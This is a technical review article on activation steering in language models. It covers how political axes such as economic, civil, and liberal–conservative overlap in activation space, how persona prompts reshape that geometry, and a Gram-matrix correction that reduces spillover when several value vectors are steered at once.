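The overlap makes political sense, since free-market economics and civil liberties both involve a smaller role for the state. Some of it may also come from the dataset, because the word "regulation" is on the lists of ideas for both economic equality and civil authority. GPT-4o therefore had instructions to argue for regulation from the left on one axis and from the right on another. The plot also shows only two of the model's 4,096 dimensions, so groups that overlap in it may be far apart in the full space.

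Someone who favours free markets and civil liberties is right-wing on the first and left-wing on the second. If the overlap is real, a model that places those two ideas close together should express this mixed stance more easily than a single left–right line would suggest. The opposite pairing, left-wing on economics and right-wing on civil liberties, would also be close together. A consistently left-wing position, which combines equality and liberty, would be harder to express.

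### Correlations early and late in the model

The clearest numbers are for Llama 3 8B, with vectors made from the first principal component. The cosine similarity between the economic equality vector and the civil authority vector was 0.85 at layer 8, an angle of about 32 degrees, and −0.17 at layer 28, about 100 degrees. In this method the authority vector is the liberty vector reversed, so the cosine similarity between equality and liberty went from −0.85 to 0.17.

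The layer 8 figure suggests that pushing a model towards equality would also push it strongly towards authority, against the usual left–right pattern. The layer 28 figure suggests that the same push would move it slightly towards liberty, as the middle hypothesis predicts. The cosine at layer 28 is small but still about ten times what two random directions would typically give, so "weakly entangled" describes the directions better than "disentangled", the word Hu and colleagues use.

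The layer 8 figure may not reflect political content. Left-wing and right-wing statements barely separate in the early layers, and the first principal component captures whatever varies most across the pairs, which could be tone or length. If both vectors picked up the same non-political difference, they would line up closely, and their signs would be close to arbitrary. The figure might then drop by layer 28 more because the vectors begin to capture political content than because two political ideas separate.

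It is also unclear which vectors the numbers refer to. The text names equality and authority, but the chart in Hu and colleagues' conference version has no equality vector, only liberty, progress, authority and tradition. If 0.85 is really the cosine between authority and tradition, it is unsurprising, since both are right-wing ideas. The text does separately mention a positive correlation between authority and tradition in the early layers.

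### Reading the four axes

The linear probes distinguished left from right on all four axes. Hu and colleagues took the best layer for each axis and averaged the results, which gave accuracies from 92 percent in Gemma 1B to 96 percent in Llama 3 8B. Mean-difference vectors had accuracies from 64 to 92 percent. The first principal component did much worse, at 50 to 84 percent, where 50 percent is chance.

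The civil axis had the lowest probe accuracy in all eight models. In Llama 3 8B it was 92 percent, compared with 99 percent for the economic and diplomatic axes and 97 percent for the society axis. The confusion over guns is one possible reason, though civil liberties may just be harder to classify.

A single left–right probe also did well on statements like the ones it was trained on. But when Hu and colleagues tested the probes in Llama 3 8B on new material from the 8values quiz and an AllSides exercise in rating bias, the single probe's accuracy fell while the four specialised probes stayed accurate. The middle hypothesis predicts this difference, but the strong one does not.

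Hu and colleagues tested each specialised probe on its own axis and then on the whole collection, including statements about the other three axes. A probe trained on economics can recognise a left-wing statement about religion only if it detects something the axes share. High accuracy on the whole collection is therefore evidence of a common left–right component, even though the comparison was meant to show the value of separating the axes.

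The shared component might simply represent the word the model is about to produce. For the detection tests, Hu and colleagues added the phrase "The leaning is" after each statement, which improved accuracy more than the other additions they tried. The next word after this phrase would be one such as "left" or "right", and that word is the same whatever the topic. They left the phrase out when making vectors for steering, so the detection scores do not carry over directly to those vectors.

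### Steering on economic questions

Hu and colleagues found that interventions in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B worked best. When they intervened very early or very late, the activations either moved far outside their normal range or hardly moved. A leftward push at layer 15 shifted the activations for both left-wing and right-wing economic statements, and by the later layers both had moved towards the region that left-wing statements normally occupy.

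The researchers steered layers 15 to 25 of Mistral-7B together and asked it whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. Without steering, the model gave both sides. When steered left, it challenged the idea on the grounds that inheritance does not reflect a person's own effort. When steered right, it gave a hesitant and slightly garbled defence at strength 1.5 and an enthusiastic one at strength 2, but at 2.5 the answer broke down into phrases like "fully support agree agree". The usable range was narrow even when steering along one axis.

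A push can also fail while the text stays coherent. Hu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a statement in favour of taxing the rich to help the poor, and used the logit lens to find the most likely next word at each layer. With a rightward push, that word was "negative" in the middle layers but "subject" in the last two, the start of an answer calling the question subjective. In Llama 3 8B, pushing against the leaning of the input made the word "neutral" more likely. If a model leans left on both halves of a mixed stance, one half needs a rightward push, and the model might respond to it by refusing to take sides. Some topics, such as healthcare, were also hard to steer.

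Both of these examples are about economics. Hu and colleagues did not measure how steering one axis affected the other three, and they left the use of several vectors at once to future work.

### Why a low cosine does not guarantee independent control

Spillover depends on how the later layers turn the activation into an answer, which the cosine between two vectors does not tell you.

Let u be the equality vector and v the liberty vector, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Suppose the model's support for abortion rights equals the activation's position along a third direction, g = 0.6u + 0.8v. A push of size α along v raises that support by 0.8α. A push of the same size along u raises it by 0.6α, three quarters as much, even though the cosine between u and v is zero.

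This could easily happen in practice. Hu and colleagues found v by looking for what distinguishes two sets of civil statements. Tiwari and colleagues' experiment showed that such a difference need not be what drives the model's answers. Conversely, two vectors may have a high cosine because they share a component that affects neither answer, and would then steer more independently than the cosine suggests.

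Hu and colleagues intervened at layers 15 to 25, but the low cosine of −0.17 was measured at layer 28. The results also come from different models, the cosine from Llama 3 8B and the inheritance answers from Mistral-7B.

A direct test would push the model along each of the four vectors in turn and score its answers on all four axes. The scores would form a four-by-four table, with the intended effects on the diagonal and the effects on the other axes everywhere else. Each axis would need its own scale, because models move more easily on some axes than on others. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), for instance, political prompts moved models much less on the diplomatic axis than on the other three.

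### How the Political Compass is scored

The Political Compass, an online test with two axes, offers a smaller version of that table. Respondents read 62 propositions, for example that economic globalisation should serve humanity before multinational companies, and pick one of four answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each answer adds or subtracts points, and the totals place the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, both running from −10 to 10.

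The test's makers keep the weights secret. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked them out by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the website and fitting a linear model to the coordinates it returned. The model's typical error on held-out sets was under 0.004 points. They found that 18 of the 62 propositions count only towards the economic axis, 43 only towards the social axis, and one towards neither.

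Each question counts toward only one coordinate, so if steering moves both, the model must have changed its answers to two separate groups of questions. The coordinates are scaled differently, though. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average and the social coordinate by 0.47, so a two-point shift takes about two such changes on economic questions and about four on social ones.

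Debevc and colleagues also found two ways a coordinate can move without any change in political views. A model that strongly disagrees with every proposition scores 0.0 on the economic axis and 4.36 on the social axis, which makes it look authoritarian. The economic score is zero because agreement is left-wing on half of the economic propositions and right-wing on the other half, but the social propositions are not balanced in this way. A steering vector that only made the model more disagreeable would therefore seem to move it on the social axis alone. Random answers average to the centre of the compass, so a vector that damages the model can appear to make it moderate.

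### One vector on two axes

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B with a single liberal–conservative vector and scored it on the Political Compass. They used 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts to fit a probe to each of the model's 1,024 attention heads. The best probe was right 90 percent of the time. At the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, they added the mean difference between the two groups' activations, with a strength of 25. Each test used 11 wordings of the instructions.

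In English, steering moved the answers towards the target ideology in both directions with all 11 wordings, so the vector changes answers on a broad political test. Gurgurov and colleagues plot the average compass positions before and after steering, but they do not state how many points the economic and social coordinates moved, so there is no figure for how closely the two axes are linked.

Even if this vector moved the model far on both axes, the model may still have separate economic and social directions, because the vector, like Kim and colleagues' probe, can blend the two.

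Gurgurov and colleagues also tried the English vector in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, and it shifted the answers. But the number of unusable answers often rose in these languages, while in English it stayed below two. In Turkish, a liberal push of strength 25 left an average of 33 of the 62 propositions without a usable answer, compared with fewer than one before steering. In Romanian, a conservative push raised the number from about 3 to 26. Coordinates based on so few answers are weak evidence about either axis.

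### One vector for each axis

Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, came closer to testing the axes separately. They turned Political Compass statements into pairs with opposing views and trained one set of vectors on the economic pairs and another on the social pairs. They tested Mistral-7B and a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model in English, Urdu and Punjabi. The goal was to make answers more neutral by shrinking each model's lean instead of moving it to a chosen position.

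They compared two kinds of vector. One came from the weights of a probe at a single layer, and they applied it only at that layer. The other was a weighted average of the vectors from five layers, and they added this average at all five. They measured bias by counting words from two lists per axis, for example "diversity" against "traditional" on the social axis and "redistribute" against "free market" on the economic axis. The table shows roughly how much each vector reduced bias on its own axis.

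| Type of vector | Social bias | Economic bias |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five layers | 50% | Under 5% |
| Single layer | Under 5% | 28–30% at best |

The two figures in each row come from different vectors. In the first row, a social vector changed social bias by 50 percent, and an economic vector changed economic bias by less than 5 percent. The small figure means that the economic vector barely worked, so the row is not evidence that the social axis can move while the economic axis stays put. Nadeem and colleagues do not report how the social vector affected economic answers or how the economic vector affected social ones, which would show whether either axis can move alone. They report "some entanglement between social and economic axes" but do not say how much.

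The scoring would make those numbers hard to trust anyway. An answer with none of the listed words gets a bias score of zero, so a bland or evasive answer counts as neutral. The lists also nearly overlap, since "equality" counts as socially progressive and "inequality" as economically left-wing. A model that wrote more about economic equality could shift its social score without expressing a view on any social question.

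A separate test in Urdu used a classifier to judge agreement with the propositions. After steering, the economic and social scores of both models moved towards the centre. Mistral's economic score went from 2.5 to 0.0 and its social score from 1.23 to 0.5, while DeepSeek's economic score went from −1.0 to 0.0 and its social score from −1.23 to 0.2. The results do not separate the effect of the economic vector from that of the social one.

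A prompting experiment hints that models' answers can move separately on the economic and social axes. When Debevc and colleagues asked models to answer as a left-wing authoritarian, most models' economic answers moved left, but their social answers stayed near chance, so these models did not express the full mixture requested.

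## How moving one concept moves others, and how a persona changes the pattern

Austin Kozlowski, a researcher at the University of Chicago, and several coauthors have studied steering outside politics. For hundreds of pairs of everyday concepts, such as soft–hard and kind–cruel, they measured how steering a model along one concept shifts its judgements on the other. They found that this spillover grows with the cosine between the two concepts' directions, as the middle hypothesis predicts for guns and abortion. But their latest study found that the cosines change when a prompt gives the model a political persona.

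### Axes built from antonyms

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, built 28 axes from pairs of antonyms. They took word vectors from the model's embedding matrix, the table that turns each token into numbers before the first layer. For each axis, they computed the difference between the vectors in each of ten pairs with a similar contrast in meaning, such as good–bad and great–awful, scaled the differences to the same length, and averaged them. A word's position on an axis is the cosine between its vector and the axis.

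They compared these positions with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on the same scales. In Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the positions of the 301 words they analysed correlated with the average human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

The angles between the axes also matched human associations, such as people's tendency to call the same things soft and kind. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the cosine between two axes correlated at 0.76 with how closely people's ratings on the two scales went together. Many cosines were below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. The model has more than enough dimensions to keep 28 axes perpendicular, so lack of space does not explain the overlap. The overlap seems to carry meaning, since removing much of it with a transformation reduced the match with human ratings by about 20 percent.

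Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people's ratings on dozens of scales mostly reflect three underlying dimensions: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. The models have a similar structure. Three principal components captured 40 to 55 percent of the variation in the words' positions, compared with about 11 percent if the 28 scales had been unrelated. The first component was good–bad in all three Gemma models. The second, unlike in people, was closer to colourful–bland than to strong–weak.

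A shared good–bad dimension could matter for mixed stances, because a stance on guns or abortion is partly a judgement about what is good. If both issues depend heavily on that dimension, shifting a model's stance on one could also shift its stance on the other. The 2025 study can't test this, because it has no axes for policy issues. Kozlowski and colleagues also left out the survey's liberal–conservative scale because its ratings varied too much.

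### Spillover in small and large models

To measure spillover, they asked a model whether it associated a word such as "winter" more with "kind" or with "cruel", and recorded the probability of each answer. Then they moved the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" by 35 percent of its length and asked again. Any change in the kind–cruel answer was spillover. In the smallest Gemma model, for the most closely aligned pairs of axes, moving a word along one axis shifted the answer on the other by about 10 percentage points on average. The shifts were smaller in the two larger models but still rose with the cosine between the axes.

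Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the test in the models' hidden layers, where most steering takes place. They used 32 axes and 360 words in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. They added each axis at a third of the activation's length, and only at the positions of the word being judged, such as "piano". This made the test strict, because the added axis could not directly raise the probability of an answer such as "soft". It could affect the answer only by changing how the model represented "piano". Spillover still followed the cosine in both size and direction, and two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

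The spillover was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the effect on the intended axis was also smaller, by a factor of about ten. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore conclude that the larger model is harder to steer in general, and that its concepts are not necessarily further apart. For a user, the ratio of spillover to intended effect matters more than the absolute size of the spillover. Suppose a push moves a small model 20 points towards gun control and 8 points towards abortion rights, while the same push moves a large model 2 and 0.8 points. Moving the large model 20 points on guns would take a push about ten times as strong, which would also move it 8 points on abortion.

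Some evidence suggests that the axes overlap less in the larger model. Three components explained more than 45 percent of the variation among the axes in the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33 percent in the 70-billion-parameter model. If the axes were perpendicular, the figure would be 9 percent. The overlap in the larger model is still large for a space of 8,192 dimensions.

A firm answer can also hide spillover. In Qwen3 1.7B, many effects looked close to zero because the model started out almost certain of one answer, and a probability of 0.99 has little room to rise. When Kozlowski and Boutyline measured the change in log-odds instead, the cluster of near-zero effects disappeared. For the same reason, steering a model's stance on guns could appear to have no effect on its firm support for abortion rights.

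### Where the cosine misleads

Across many pairs of concepts, the cosine is a useful forecast of how much steering towards one will move the other, and *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) uses it this way when steering towards several values. It can still be badly wrong for a single pair. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.60, but pushing a model towards nervousness changed its carelessness by only 18 percent as much as its nervousness.

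The cosine between two steering vectors can also underestimate how much steering one trait changes another. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) made steering vectors for the Big Five personality traits in two models of eight billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini rated the steered answers on each trait from 1 to 5. In the Llama model, switching from steering against openness to steering towards it raised openness by 3.1 points and lowered neuroticism by 3.5. After they made all five vectors exactly perpendicular, the same switch raised openness by 2.9 points and lowered neuroticism by 3.0, so most of the spillover remained even though the cosine was zero.

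Later layers may use several vectors to produce one answer, as in the earlier example of equality and liberty. The judge may also have contributed, since a cheerful, curious answer can seem both open and emotionally stable. The perpendicular vectors also made the text less fluent, perhaps because the part that the original vectors shared helped the model write well.

Braun found that two vectors for the same concept can differ, so a cosine between two concepts should be compared with the cosine between two vectors for the same concept. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) allows this comparison for emotion directions in a speech model, because it built each direction twice, once from each of two separate groups of speakers. The two "angry" directions had a cosine of 0.65 with each other, only slightly higher than the 0.60 between "angry" and "surprise", and steering towards anger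 tended to fail. Steering towards sadness worked, and the cosine between the two sadness directions was 0.58 higher than the cosine between sadness and the closest other emotion.

Finally, the relation depends on how researchers make the vectors. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested 20 human values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory places around a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones, such as self-direction and conformity, far apart. Neighbouring values are 18 degrees apart, so the theory predicts a cosine for every pair. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the cosines between mean-difference vectors had a rank correlation of 0.46 with these predictions. The correlation was between 0.03 and 0.12 for vectors that an optimiser had trained to produce the desired answers.

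Mean-difference vectors and optimised vectors steered the target value about equally well. But steering with a mean-difference vector tended to raise neighbouring values and lower opposing ones, while optimised vectors affected other values with no such pattern. Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into a chat model, cut the correlation for mean-difference vectors from 0.46 to 0.24. The angles between concepts can therefore change even within one model family and with one method of computing the vectors.

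### What a one-sentence persona does

All of these experiments treat the angle between two concepts as a property of the model and the recipe. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested whether the angle also depends on the persona the model is given. They gave Llama 3.1 8B one of four system prompts, which are instructions that precede the conversation. Three told the model to respond as an American liberal Democrat, an American conservative Republican or a helpful AI assistant, and the fourth was empty.

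Under each prompt, the researchers inserted common English words into five short questions, such as one asking what comes to mind when you hear the word. They averaged the activations at the final token of each question to get vectors for 9,493 words at layer 24 of 32. They then built 33 axes, including a liberal–conservative axis, from ten antonym pairs each. They did this separately for each prompt, so every persona had its own set of axes.

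With no persona, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was almost unrelated to its position on the good–bad axis, with a correlation of 0.02. The assistant prompt raised the correlation only to 0.21. Under the liberal persona, words nearer the liberal end were also nearer the good end, with a correlation of 0.75. Under the conservative persona, words nearer the conservative end were nearer the good end, with a correlation of 0.79.

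The axes themselves moved in the same way, though the numbers are smaller. The cosine between the liberal and good ends was 0.39 under the liberal persona and −0.47 under the conservative one. To see how a cosine of 0.39 can go with a correlation of 0.75, let a and b be the two axes and C the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Ignoring small differences in the lengths of the word vectors, the correlation between the words' positions is

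aᵀCb / √(aᵀCa · bᵀCb)

The correlation equals the cosine only if the words vary by the same amount in every direction. It is higher than the cosine if they vary most along directions that both axes share.

Attitudes to the parties changed the most. "Liberal" (as opposed to "conservative") had a cosine of 0.52 with "us" (as opposed to "them") under the liberal persona and −0.48 under the conservative one. Other changes were smaller. "Collective" (as opposed to "individual") had cosines of 0.29 to 0.38 with "good", "strong", "successful" and "us" under the liberal persona, but nearly zero with all four under the conservative one. "Hard" had a cosine of 0.39 with "conservative" under the conservative persona and only 0.08 under the liberal one. Across all 528 pairs of axes, the cosines differed between the two personas by about 0.10 on average.

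Some of these differences may reflect the answer the model is about to give. The model prepares its reply at the final token of a question, and a model playing a conservative character will prepare a conservative reply when asked about a word. When Kozlowski and colleagues instead averaged over all the tokens after the system prompt, the pattern of differences was nearly the same (the two versions correlated at 0.95), but the differences were about half as large.

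### The same shift in eight models and in partisan text

The researchers repeated the analysis in seven more chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the conservative cosines from the liberal ones to isolate what the persona changed. These differences had an average correlation of 0.84 between pairs of models, so the reorganisation is not specific to Llama 3.1 8B.

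Kozlowski and colleagues also compared the personas with real partisan language. They trained separate word2vec models on liberal and conservative text, using 69 million tokens of news, podcasts and campaign emails for each side. Word2vec is an older method that learns one fixed vector per word from the words around it. The differences between these two models correlated at 0.64, on average, with the differences between the personas in the language models. That is a strong match for such different methods, but they chose the word2vec settings after trying several, which may have inflated the correlation. They suggest that a persona prompt creates something like the space that training on that side's texts alone would produce.

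If so, a persona will tend to bring along traits that usually appear together in texts about it. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about an invented character with two unrelated traits, a love of owls and a love of acacia trees. When they then told the model in a system prompt to prefer owls, it named the acacia as its favourite tree in 56 percent of answers, compared with none for a model not trained on the documents. The rates for two other invented characters were 47 and 45 percent. In the same way, a prompt that mentions only gun control might bring in support for abortion rights. Hahm and colleagues did not test a prompt that asked for one trait and ruled out the other, which is closer to what the user wants.

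### Spillover follows the persona

Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether the new angles affect what the model does. They pushed Llama 3.1 8B along one axis and measured its judgements of 1,000 words on another, repeating this for all 1,056 ordered pairs of different axes. They then tested how well different sets of cosines predicted the spillover from one axis to the other under each persona.

| Source of the cosines | Correlation with spillover, liberal persona | Correlation with spillover, conservative persona |
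|---|---|---|
| Same persona | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Helpful assistant | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Opposite persona | 0.44 | 0.57 |

A persona's own geometry gave the best prediction, and the opposite persona's gave the worst. The gaps are moderate because the two personas share most of their geometry. For example, "kind" is close to "good" in both. The opposite persona's cosines explained more than half as much variance as the persona's own.

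The more direct test compared the differences between the two personas. When two axes were more closely aligned under the liberal persona than under the conservative one, steering along the first also tended to affect the second more under the liberal persona. The correlation between the differences in alignment and the differences in steering effect was 0.69, so alignment accounts for a little under half of the variation in how the effect changed between personas.

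This test was less strict than the one in April. Kozlowski and colleagues added the axis at the final token, just before the answer, where a push can directly raise the probability of an answer word, so they left out each axis's effect on its own scale. But if "soft" overlaps with "good", a push towards "soft" there may also make the word "good" more likely without changing any judgement. Repeating the test with the push at the word being judged, as Kozlowski and Boutyline did, would show how much of the 0.69 depends on this.

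### Fixed probes under a changing persona

In a related experiment, Kozlowski and colleagues used probes for truth and morality that they had trained on uncontroversial statements, without any persona. The probes remained accurate on ordinary facts and actions under both personas, with one partial exception. On controversial ones, their readings followed the persona. For actions that conservatives usually approve of, the median probability of "acceptable" was 67 to 97 percent under the conservative persona and 3 to 21 percent under the liberal one, depending on the type of probe. The 30 topics included abortion and gun ownership, but the researchers pooled them, so we can't tell whether the readings for those two issues shifted by the same amount.

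Even with a conservative Republican persona, Llama 3.1 8B rarely denied the reality of climate change. Without a persona, it tended to endorse liberal positions, although its liberal–conservative and good–bad axes were almost unrelated in that condition. Both results count against the strong hypothesis because they suggest that the model's positions on the issues need not match its attitude to a political label.

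Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a similar dependence on role outside politics. They trained a probe in Gemma 3 27B to separate true answers from false ones, then had the model process a scripted argument between two copies of a language model about whether they were conscious. The probe's readings for statements about consciousness swung back and forth as the two sides took turns. In other conversations, the readings for basic science facts hardly changed. A plainly fictional story shifted the readings much less than a conversation in which the model had played a part.

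In some cases, the same steering vector had opposite effects at different points in one conversation. A vector for views on guns that researchers calibrate on an empty prompt may therefore behave differently when the model plays a character. Researchers should build and test the vector with the user's persona in place.

### Could a prompt loosen the link?

If context partly determines how entangled two concepts are, it can weaken the link as well as strengthen it. Both partisan prompts tied the liberal–conservative axis to good and bad, but only the liberal prompt tied "collective" to "good"; the conservative prompt left those two nearly perpendicular. In the earlier example of guns and abortion, a cosine of 0.5 left a 60-degree slice for the mixed stance. The slice would widen to 84 degrees if a description of the user's character lowered the cosine to 0.1, and shrink to 37 degrees if a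 party label raised it to 0.8.

None of these studies tested mixed political stances. The steering experiments measured word associations, such as whether "piano" is soft or hard, and a model's associations with the word "gun" are not the same as its position on background checks. *Persona Perspectives* used only two personas, both consistent. The persona of a Democrat who opposes abortion, or of a Republican who wants stricter gun laws, might produce a new arrangement of the axes, or the model might fall back on the nearest familiar persona or a mixture of familiar ones.

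It would be hard to tell which of these had happened from the liberal–conservative axis alone. Averaging its cosines with "good" under the two personas gives (0.39 − 0.47)/2 = −0.04, which is about what the model shows with no persona. A mixed persona with a cosine near zero could therefore be a real combination of views, a blurred average, or a model that had ignored the prompt. Separate axes for guns and abortion would be more informative. If the mixed persona worked, "good" should align with gun control on the gun axis and with abortion restrictions on the abortion axis, and pushing the model towards gun control should no longer also push it towards abortion rights.

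## Steering along several directions at once

To produce the user's persona by steering alone, researchers would have to steer the model right on abortion and left on guns in the same answer. If the two directions overlap, steering on each issue also shifts the model's stance on the other and partly cancels the steering there. The size of that loss depends on the angle between the directions, and a short formula corrects for it but requires a larger steering vector.

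### Adding five vectors together

*Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024) is an early test. It used vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat: opposition to immigration, agreeableness, wealth-seeking, political sycophancy and myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later). Each vector was a mean difference over 500 two-choice questions in which one answer matched the behaviour. Steering with one vector at a time could both increase and decrease every behaviour except sycophancy.

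They then merged the five vectors into one and applied it at layer 15. They tried eight versions, using a sum or an average, with or without a separately tuned strength for each behaviour, and adding or subtracting the result. Only myopia still moved substantially in the intended direction. Adding the merged vector generally made the answers less hostile to immigration and subtracting it made them more hostile, the reverse of the intended effect. With some versions, the model gave the same answer to nearly every question.

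Putting each vector in a different layer, from 11 to 15, worked better. Myopia and wealth-seeking moved about as much as they had alone, and at a strength of 1 the model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points. But anti-immigration answers shifted only under weak steering, which moved agreeableness in the wrong direction. This may be partly because a single overall strength multiplied all five vectors. At a strength of 1, agreeableness was steered twice as strongly as had worked best for it alone.

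Vectors inserted at separate layers can still overlap, because each layer adds its output to a running total that passes up through the model. A vector inserted at layer 11 is still largely present when the next one is added at layer 15. The experiment also always increased all five behaviours or decreased all five, so it did not test anything like a mixed stance.

### What a combined push delivers

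In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues worked out what happens when several vectors go in at one layer. Let d₁ to d_K be directions of length 1, and let D be the matrix with these directions as its columns. The intervention is

h′ = h + Dα = h + α₁d₁ + … + α_K d_K

where α lists the steering strengths. A second list, w, holds the request, meaning how far the activation should move along each direction. The naive method uses the request as the strengths, α = w. The activation then moves along direction j by

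dⱼ·(Dw) = Σₖ (dⱼ·dₖ) wₖ = (Gw)ⱼ

Here G = DᵀD is the Gram matrix, which contains the inner products between all pairs of directions. These are cosines because the directions have length 1. The naive method therefore produces Gw instead of w, and the two are equal only if the directions are perpendicular.

Take two directions, the first for abortion and the second for guns, with the conservative end of each as the positive one. Suppose their cosine is 0.8. The Gram matrix has 1 in both diagonal entries and 0.8 in the other two. The user wants a conservative position on abortion and a liberal one on guns, so the request is (1, −1). Naive steering delivers

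(1 − 0.8, 0.8 − 1) = (0.2, −0.2)

With the mixed request, the stances on both issues move in the requested directions, but only a fifth as far as the user asked. A consistently conservative request of (1, 1) produces (1.8, 1.8), so the same steering strengths move a consistent stance nine times as far as a mixed one.

### The correction and its price

To deliver exactly w, the strengths must satisfy Gα = w, so

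α = G⁻¹w

For two directions with cosine similarity c, the inverse G⁻¹ has 1/(1 − c²) on the diagonal and −c/(1 − c²) off the diagonal. With c = 0.8, the mixed request requires steering strengths of (5, −5), while the consistent one requires about (0.56, 0.56).

The damage to the text depends on the length of the whole push, Dα. Its squared length is αᵀGα = wᵀG⁻¹w, which is 2/(1 − c) for the mixed request and 2/(1 + c) for the consistent one. At c = 0.8, the lengths are 3.16 and 1.05. Dα is the shortest push that delivers the requested amounts, because any other consists of Dα plus a part perpendicular to both directions, which adds length.

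| Cosine between the issues | Push for (1, −1) | Push for (1, 1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.15 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 3.16 | 1.05 | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 6.32 | 1.01 | 6.2 |

The mixed stance is impossible only at a cosine of exactly 1, where the two directions are the same and any push moves both issues together. In practice it becomes unreachable at lower cosines, because too long a push makes the text incoherent, as it did in Kim and colleagues' essays. If the longest usable push is 2 units, then at a cosine of 0.8 it can move the model 1.9 units on each issue toward a consistent stance, but only 0.63 toward a mixed one.

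For equal and opposite requests on two issues, the correction only multiplies the naive strengths by five, so raising the overall strength would have the same effect. The correction matters more when the request is to change one issue and leave the other alone. For example, a request of (1, 0) asks for a move to the right on abortion and no change on guns. Naive steering produces (1, 0.8), and changing the overall strength doesn't improve that ratio. The corrected strengths are about (2.78, −2.22), with a push of length 1.67. This may be the more realistic case, because the models that Kim and colleagues tested leaned somewhat liberal without steering. To express a mixed stance, a model that already favours gun control only needs to move right on abortion, but that still takes a longer push than moving right on both issues.

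These numbers are illustrative and assume a linear readout, meaning that the model's stance on each issue is proportional to the activation's position along that issue's direction and depends on nothing else. The earlier example of equality and liberty broke this assumption because the model's support for abortion rights depended on a third direction. In such a case, the matrix to invert is M, which records how much each steering strength changes each stance the model expresses.

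Pan and colleagues tried to measure M for their values. When the pushes were small enough for the effects to be proportional, changing a strength by one unit moved the scores by only about a hundredth of a point on a ten-point scale. The standard deviation of the effects across questions was nearly twelve times their average. Correcting with these estimates meant raising all the values at once, so the researchers kept G⁻¹.

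They also offer a second, weaker derivation. It chooses α to maximise wᵀMα − λ‖Dα‖², a weighted total of the effects minus a penalty for long pushes, and the solution is α = G⁻¹Mᵀw/(2λ). This matches the correction only if M is a multiple of the identity matrix, in which case each strength changes only its own value and there is no spillover to correct. If the readout is linear along the steering directions, M equals G and the formula gives back the naive strengths. The formula differs from the correction because spillover can raise the weighted total, while someone who asks for particular positions on particular issues wants it removed.

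### Four values in answers about climate

Pan and colleagues tested the correction on questions about climate change from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They had a language model label 1,255 questions for 12 values, then merged the values into four: scientific accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. To make a steering vector for each value, they averaged the difference between activations under a prompt with a suitable persona, such as an environmental justice advocate, and activations under a neutral prompt.

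The main test used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and 200 questions. Each request targeted one value and left the other three at zero. DeepSeek-Chat then compared the steered answer with an unsteered one and chose the one that emphasized a given value more, by majority of three votes. The target effect is the share of comparisons that the steered answer won on the requested value, counting ties as half. Spillover is the same share averaged over the other three values. The net steering effect is the target effect minus spillover, so it is zero if steering raises all four values equally.

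Without the correction, the target effect was 55.2 percent and spillover was 49.4 percent, a net effect of 5.9 points after rounding. With the correction, the target effect was 56.8 percent and spillover was 42.9 percent, a net effect of 14.0 points. The correction increased the net effect mostly by reducing emphasis on the other values, and it hardly changed emphasis on the requested one.

One question was how to get a landlord to install better insulation, and the requested value was scientific accuracy. The naive answer covered cost savings and property value, which belong to the economic value. The corrected answer suggested checking the attic and walls, taking photos, and measuring how well the insulation resists heat.

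The researchers compared several ways of making the vectors and summarised each Gram matrix by its condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. The condition number is 1 for perpendicular directions and grows as they overlap more. Its square root is the ratio of the longest push to the shortest for requests of equal size. In the guns and abortion example, the condition number is 9, so the mixed push is three times as long as the consistent one.

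| How the vectors were made | Condition number | Net effect, naive | Net effect, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference over all questions | 24.4 | 5.9 | 14.0 |
| Difference from a single pair of prompts | 14.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| First principal component | 7.8 | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| Probe weights | 1.9 | 5.8 | (little to correct) |

Putting each value in its own layer, the method that had looked promising in 2024, gave a net effect of only 1.5.

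The gain was smaller in other models. With mean-difference vectors, the net effect rose from 1.0 to 3.4 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.5 to 7.2 in Qwen2.5 7B. On a second set of questions, about medical ethics, it rose from 2.5 to 14.2. When Pan and colleagues steered with eight or ten climate values instead of four, naive steering did worse than no steering, with a net effect of about −3.5, while the net effect of corrected steering stayed positive. The experiments involved about 128,000 comparisons in total.
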